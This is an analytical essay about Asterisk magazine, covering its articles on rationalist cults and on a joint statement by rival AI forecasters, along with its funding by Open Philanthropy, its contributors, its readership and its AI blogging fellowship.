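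Many academics who study abusive groups treat the groups' beliefs as secondary and think control comes from isolation, threats or lack of sleep. Brennan disagrees, as did most of the interviewees. For years before the violence began, the Zizians had argued for an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even if you have to break rules. Someone who does both can cause a disaster by acting on a bad idea.

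Brennan also blames the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding series of posts, for implicitly promising readers an art of thinking that will fix their lives and let them shape humanity's future. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, who are also the least able to leave a group that mistreats them. Many of them believe that AI may soon kill everyone and that they lack the skills to prevent it, so they attach themselves to any project that might help. Dill convinced some of his followers that he would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, a belief that would justify any sacrifice to cure him.

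Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Collier had raised the same worry with McKenzie, but her friends had been right about some things, whereas Brennan was writing about people whose friends got things catastrophically wrong.

The most convincing evidence came from asking people what they did all day. Members of the worst groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about questions such as whether eating the last chip meant you planned to let your comrades down. Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, learned to drive and got programming jobs. The pattern also held inside Leverage, where teams with practical goals, like the one incubating a cryptocurrency, coped better than those that spent their days "debugging" each other's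 minds. Since both kinds of team belonged to the same organization, the comparison weakens the claim that beliefs caused most of the harm. But unhappiness may also have led to the long conversations, because an unhappy group has more to talk about.

A stranger would probably not have got these interviews, since the community is often hostile to outsiders. But there are no former Zizians to interview. Brennan writes that anything said about them is "inherently speculative", then in the next paragraph calls the evidence that decision theory drove their violence "unequivocal". Rationalists care a great deal about ideas and may be too ready to believe that an idea caused a killing. Brennan also doesn't establish that rationalists have unusually many cults. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Brennan takes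 this possibility seriously but has no comparison group to test it.

Outsiders had covered the subject before. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist Death*, written after a week of reading online forums, Read asked why rationalism was a breeding ground for such groups. The New York Times ran an article on the rationalists days before Brennan's came out, and SFist, in *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), found it remarkable that the Times never mentioned the Zizians.

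The national press does not seem to have taken up Brennan's article, but it did well online. The Browser's *Rationalist Life* recommended it to general readers as analysis "by an insider". On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the thread *Why are there so many rationalist cults?* drew more than 500 comments within a day. The user skrebbel praised the article's "proper original research". Another, meowface, thought it was basically the only fair look at the phenomenon, and was not surprised because Asterisk is "basically 'rationalist magazine'". A third, pavlov, thought Brennan had tried very hard to find something nice to say. One reader who had never heard of rationalists finished the article without knowing much more about them. Brennan explains odd terms in footnotes, but doesn't explain how a project about thinking clearly came to revolve around AI.

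Han's and Brennan's articles are hard to reconcile with Collier's 2022 rule against inside baseball. Six deaths are of obvious public interest, unlike the prose style of LessWrong, but even Brennan ends with advice for rationalists. Brennan suggests that they have several friends who aren't rationalists, keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and consider ruling out some acts, such as murder, however good the argument for them.

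### A joint statement by rival forecasters

In November 2025 Asterisk's blog published a list of points on which two groups of writers agreed, though they had published opposed forecasts about AI that April. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors, tells a detailed story in which AIs take over AI research, progress accelerates, and by the end of 2027 there is a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt a new technology and learn to rely on it.

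The joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), grew out of a workshop in July 2025. People from both camps spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

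Their eleven points of agreement center on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and working on its own, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that things will not be normal at all if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade. They think it probably won't arrive before 2029. They also think that by 2027 or 2028 AIs may outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, but that at the end of 2029 AIs may still be unable to book a flight reliably. In the long run, they expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

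The other six points are about policy. The authors agree that alignment is unsolved and that current AIs should not control critical systems. They want AI companies to allow audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that a rapid, secret jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

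They still disagree about most of what comes later.

| | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI would arrive | AIs automate AI research, and progress then speeds up sharply | Only through feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace |
| When | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; humans will still beat the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years |
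| What high benchmark scores mean | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is close | They don't show that AI can do the job |
| How to keep strong AGI safe | Solve alignment, because other controls will probably fail | Alignment helps, but so will other controls |

Some of the agreement was easy to reach. If you define strong AGI as something that can do nearly any job better than a person, hardly anyone will call its arrival normal. Many of the forecasts say only that something is "possible". The *AI 2027* team also only barely agreed to "probably not before 2029". Even when they published their scenario, their median estimates were 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the year in its title.

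Both sides have been blunter elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including the idea that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, renamed AI as Normal Technology after their essay, to explain why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

The statement names a lot of benchmarks, but a newcomer can follow it without having read either forecast. Readers on Substack were grateful for it. One of them said the dispute came down to whether the main bottleneck is the AI's ability or the world around it, and asked what evidence in the next two or three years would change each side's mind. The authors had said they were working on metrics for that, but offered none.

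All the authors expected that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had mostly worked from a single prompt. The forecast therefore failed more than two years early, at least for mathematics.

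The authors also expected AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, as long as it automates only parts of the work. They didn't say how much would count as dramatic. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. All the authors had wanted this kind of information to reach the public quickly.

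The predictions of slow adoption and patchy reliability have been more accurate. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help.

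### How the methods compare

Harms and others complained that Collier had misdescribed the views of the MIRI book's authors. The joint statement avoided this problem because Kapoor and colleagues wrote it with their opponents, who could correct any misdescription in the draft. The drawback is that nobody argues a case at length, so the statement gives little help to a reader who wants to know which side is right.

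Piper argues a case, and because she shares MacAskill's worldview, readers can't attribute her objections to a dislike of longtermism. But she cites no survey to show what "most longtermists" believe, so outsiders have to take her word for it. Han's distance let him spot clichés that regulars may no longer notice, but he also judged the state of LessWrong after years away from it. Brennan knew the people involved far better than Han did, but readers mostly can't check what those people said because few of them gave their names.

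The editors of the first issue promised claims specific enough to be wrong. Han's complaint about Bayes met that standard, since a LessWrong reader could test it by scrolling down a page. So did the forecast about new science, which proved wrong within a year. Brennan's claim that a theory of rational choice led people to kill is far more serious and much harder to test.

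## Who pays for Asterisk, who writes it and who reads it

A magazine can criticize its own community and still belong to it. Calling Asterisk an in-group publication might mean that effective altruists and rationalists pay for it, that they write it, or that hardly anyone else reads it. One of these could be true without the others.

### Three grants from one funder

Coefficient Giving paid for the launch of Asterisk and has been its main funder since. It made three grants, worth $2.8 million in all, under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

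| Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $730,000 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA |
| April 2023 | $937,231 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA |
| May 2024 | $1,134,769 | Obelus |

Open Philanthropy made the first grant "to incubate and launch" the magazine, four months before Collier announced it. The grant came from a programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", and Open Philanthropy gave the same purpose for the second grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, described the first grant's purpose more bluntly as "growing and empowering the EA community". Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) calls the programme "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The same programme gave $2.96 million over two years to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs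 LessWrong.

Open Philanthropy funded Asterisk because it wanted a larger community, not to support a general-interest magazine for its own sake. Collier had ruled out "movement evangelism", but the two aims are compatible, since someone who enjoys an article about pandemics may start to care about preventing them without being preached to.

The first two grants went to another organization because Asterisk was not a legal entity. In 2022 Asterisk told Forum readers that its fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its legal affairs. The Centre also managed the staff's salaries and benefits. That September, the Centre's umbrella organization renamed itself Effective Ventures. *EV updates* describes how Effective Ventures began turning its sponsored projects into independent organizations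 after the FTX collapse. Asterisk has had its own nonprofit, Obelus, since 2024.

Readers contribute very little of the money. Obelus's 2024 tax return, republished on the site Siviq, lists $1,241,829 in contributions and $12,501 from selling printed copies, which was about 1% of its income. The donors' names are confidential, but if the whole May 2024 grant arrived that year, it made up more than 90% of the contributions. Obelus spent $542,823 and ended the year with $736,542 in cash, so the editors could have kept operating for more than a year if their main funder had stopped giving.

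Asterisk's editors have said that they depend too much on one donor. In 2025 they asked for $70,000 to run a fellowship for new bloggers on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. They wrote that Open Philanthropy still provided most of the funding for their programmes, and that they didn't want to be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective". Manifund's page for the project, *Asterisk Magazine*, lists two donations, of $60,000 and $10,000, which covered the whole budget. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had offered to fund the project in full, and Austin Chen of Manifund gave the $10,000. Both are from the same community as Open Philanthropy.

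### Editorial independence

Asterisk says on its current About page that it is funded by donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving, but gives no amounts. The editors say that they have "full editorial independence" and that they disclose their relationship with funders in any story that may mention those funders.

Some of the articles support the first claim. When Piper criticized MacAskill's book, Asterisk's legal sponsor was an organization that MacAskill had co-founded. Han made fun of LessWrong, which had the same main funder as Asterisk. The editors are clearly willing to annoy people connected to the magazine's funding. An article attacking Coefficient Giving's own grants would be a harder test of that willingness.

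The disclosure policy covers less than it seems to. Coefficient Giving has programmes on farm animal welfare and on the risks of advanced AI. An article about shrimp or AI could help one of these causes without naming Coefficient Giving, and the policy wouldn't require a disclosure. Han's footnote about his fee was a different kind of disclosure, because it concerned the magazine's payment to a writer.

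Obelus also had no board that could have resisted a funder. In 2024 it had one voting member, who was not independent, and its tax return listed Collier as the only director. Obelus reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy, but also that it "made all material decisions informally" and did not consistently keep written records of them. No funder had a vote, which supports the editors' case, but there was nobody else on the board to back Collier up or question her if a donor had pressured her.

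Grant records show who paid, how much and for what stated purpose, but not which articles Collier decided against or what she would have commissioned with someone else's money. A funder has no need to interfere if it picks an editor who already shares its interests. Open Philanthropy backed Asterisk before it had published anything, and Collier designed it to show off the way EAs think. The magazine would probably cover many of the funder's favourite subjects without any pressure to do so.

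The same difficulty weakens an attack on other journalism that EA donors support. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by reporters whose salaries come from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the reporters' most frequent subjects. It also noted a $1 million grant to The Argument but didn't mention Asterisk. Reporters who cover AI are likely to write about those subjects whoever pays them, and the Examiner didn't compare these reporters with others on ordinary salaries. The center's director replied that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors", and Asterisk's editors make a similar claim about their magazine.

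### Who writes for it

In August 2022 Scott Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that Asterisk's first issue would have articles by him, Kelsey Piper "and other people you might know". About half the issue was by writers who fit that description.

Asterisk's *Inaugural Issue* had ten articles, and the March 2026 science issue, which Collier introduced, had eleven. The table below counts one person per article. A writer has a strong tie if they had worked for an EA or rationalist organization or made their name writing for either community. A writer has a weak tie if they had published on the EA Forum or LessWrong, spoken at EA conferences, or worked for a group founded with EA money.

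| Known tie | First issue, 2022 | Science issue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Scott Alexander, Kelsey Piper | Leah Libresco Sargeant |
| Weak | Karson Elmgren, Kevin Esvelt, Jared Leibowich | Karson Elmgren, Abhishaike Mahajan, Karthik Tadepalli |
| None | Xander Balwit, Christopher Leslie Brown, Fred Kaplan, Stuart Ritchie, Dietrich Vollrath | Meghan Boilard, Jolie Gan, Matthew Jordan, Adam Marblestone, Andrew Miller, Alex Trembath, Afra Wang |

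That makes five out of ten in 2022 and four out of eleven in 2026. The difference is too small to show a trend, especially since the two issues have different themes, and some of the people in the bottom row may have ties that aren't public. The weak ties also vary a lot. Esvelt, an MIT biologist, works on preventing engineered pandemics, a central EA concern, while Mahajan writes mostly about biology and machine learning.

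Writers' ties to effective altruism or rationalism are not always a good guide to their articles. Sargeant once worked for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops for rationalists, but she is now better known for books on Catholicism and dependence, and she wrote for Asterisk about science fairs. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown had no such ties, but in the first issue he discussed abolition and moral progress, the subject that Piper disputed with MacAskill in the same issue.

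The writers without ties in 2026 weren't a random sample of the public. The newsletter directory Reletter reproduces some of their short Substack biographies in its entry *Asterisk Magazine*. Miller is a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, a progress studies organization, and Wang writes a newsletter about Silicon Valley and China. Boilard's full biography is "Certified Bonafide Expert of Miscellanea". Several of the new contributors are bloggers from communities close to effective altruism, which fits the magazine's shift from a movement to a place.

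Counting one issue at a time also understates how much insiders contribute, because the best-known ones appear repeatedly. Alexander has written about wine, about attempts to forecast AI, and, for the "Weird" issue, about "evil Atlantean cave dwarves". Piper returned for a panel on AI and universal basic income, and Zvi Mowshowitz explained a California AI bill. Insiders were prominent in the 2023 AI issue. Besides Alexander's forecasting article, it had an interview with Beth Barnes, whose team at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. But it also had an interview with Jeffrey Ding, a professor who studies Chinese AI.

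The editors answer that they accept pitches from anyone and have "readers and contributors all around the world". The two issues do include outsiders, but the articles on AI are more likely to be by someone the community already knows.

### Who reads it

The closest thing to a public circulation figure is the $12,501 that Obelus earned from printed copies in 2024. Asterisk's *Print Subscription* now costs $50 for four issues, so that sum would buy about 250 subscriptions. The real number could be quite different, because the price may have changed, some buyers bought single issues, and Effective Ventures may have collected part of the year's sales before Obelus took over. Even so, it is very unlikely that Asterisk sold tens of thousands of printed copies.

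The articles are free online, so the print figure is a poor measure of the total audience. The editors want to reach more people. Obelus spent $82,853 on advertising in 2024, more than six times what it earned from printed copies and about three-quarters of what it paid writers and illustrators.

For now, the print edition is hard to buy outside the United States, because the magazine ships subscriptions only within the country. The shops Asterisk lists include only one in New York, as well as Hank's Barbershop in Riverton, New Jersey. It lists none in Washington, which is odd for a magazine about policy, and none in Berkeley, where many rationalists live and Obelus has its address.

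Reletter ranked the magazine's newsletter 184th among free science publications on Substack in early 2026. The joint statement on AI had 161 likes on Substack. An article about The Telepathy Tapes, a podcast that says non-speaking autistic people can read minds, had 32, and a panel discussion on AI and the distribution of wealth had seven. Likes are a poor measure of readership, but these suggest that the newsletter's most active readers care a lot about AI.

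New issues of Asterisk now get much less attention from effective altruists than the first one did. On the EA Forum, where members vote posts up and down, Collier's 2022 announcement of the magazine has 288 points and her post about the first issue has 275. The post about the books issue got 17 points in January 2026, and the one about the science issue got 13 in March. Part of the reason is that a launch is more exciting than a thirteenth issue. EAs still respond to articles about their own causes. In 2025 a Forum member reposted *Yes, Shrimp Matter* and *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, which got 98 and 110 points. The Forum's staff posted the science issue themselves and included article summaries by GPT 5.2, although the magazine refuses any pitch containing AI-generated text.

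The clearest testimony that Asterisk can reach people outside EA comes from a Forum member who had just received the first issue. They ordered copies for their parents and parents-in-law, and offered them subscriptions if they liked it. The member described people like their parents as smart, curious newspaper subscribers, "not super technical or super online". Collier had exactly this kind of reader in mind in 2022. The member had come to EA through its fascinating problems and hadn't known what to give people who weren't drawn in by spreadsheets or "a sprawling blogosphere". They saw the magazine as "a way to introduce people to EA-adjacent ideas", which is close to what Open Philanthropy was paying for. The comment records only the member's hopes, so it isn't evidence that the parents enjoyed the magazine.

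Collier calls the magazine "broadly general interest". But she also told McKenzie that the community that probably includes both their audiences has "an enormous appetite for consuming text". She said some of its members constantly read academic papers by the dozen. That community is wider than effective altruism but far from the general public. Brennan's article on cults reached similar people when programmers argued about it on Hacker News.

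She thinks it is hard to make money from this appetite. The writers who do it best are prolific bloggers with a strong personal voice, whose readers come to feel they know them. A magazine is less personal. Collier has wondered whether she and Jake Eaton, then her co-editor, could become characters in Asterisk, but neither is naturally suited to it.

### The AI blogging fellowship

In their Manifund proposal for the 2025 fellowship, the editors complained that much writing about AI was "shallow or insular or both". They wanted fellows who knew a subject well but weren't comfortable writing in public. They also wanted fellows to take seriously the possibility that AI will transform society, and to be able to explain themselves to non-experts and "across ideological divides".

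*AI Blogging Fellowship*, an advert on effectivealtruism.org, offered 15 places. Fellows would work remotely for six weeks, about ten hours a week, and write three blog posts each, with help from the magazine's editors and a writing coach. They would receive $1,000. The mixed group of mentors included Alexander, Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic, and Dean Ball, whom the advert linked to the White House science office. It also included two writers who run their own publications, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk and Tim Lee of Understanding AI.

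More than 900 people applied for the AI fellowship, according to Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, which is at least 60 for every advertised place. The editors hadn't expected so many. The successful applicants came from "Hawaii to Dubai, and many places between" and planned to write about subjects including law, the military, robotics and development economics. Some applicants may have been drawn more by the mentors or the money than by the magazine, so the number of applications is better evidence of Asterisk's reputation among would-be AI writers than of its readership.

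The programme's second aim was to supply writers to organizations working on AI policy. These organizations had been asking the editors for recommendations, but the editors usually had nobody to suggest and hoped some of the fellows would fill those jobs. Few general-interest magazines provide this kind of service to a professional field, and it matches the "capacity building" for which Open Philanthropy made its 2024 grant. The editors also wanted fellows who could cover AI safety research critically rather than simply promote it.

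### What people call it

Alexander's descriptions are the bluntest. In August 2022 he called Asterisk "an upcoming effective altruist magazine currently headquartered in my spare bedroom" and its editor "my friend Clara". The following year he called it "a rationalist / effective altruist magazine", though the editors had left the label out of their first issue. Alexander knew the magazine's origins better than almost anyone, and he was writing for people who would take the label as a recommendation.

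Open Philanthropy described Asterisk in all three grants as "a quarterly journal focused on topics related to effective altruism, among others". In the 2024 tax return that Siviq republished, Obelus listed subjects such as politics, culture, economics and health around the world, along with science, new technology and "threats to human development and flourishing". Effective altruism isn't on that list, though most of its causes would fit there.

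People outside the two communities also use the label. The Hacker News user who praised the fairness of Brennan's article thought of Asterisk as basically a magazine for rationalists, and meant it kindly. Supporters sometimes describe it more loosely. When Chen gave money to the fellowship, he called the magazine one of the biggest successes in "EA/rat-adjacent public comms" ("rat" is short for rationalist). In the same comment, he wished somebody would start a magazine as good as Asterisk "for AI safety itself".
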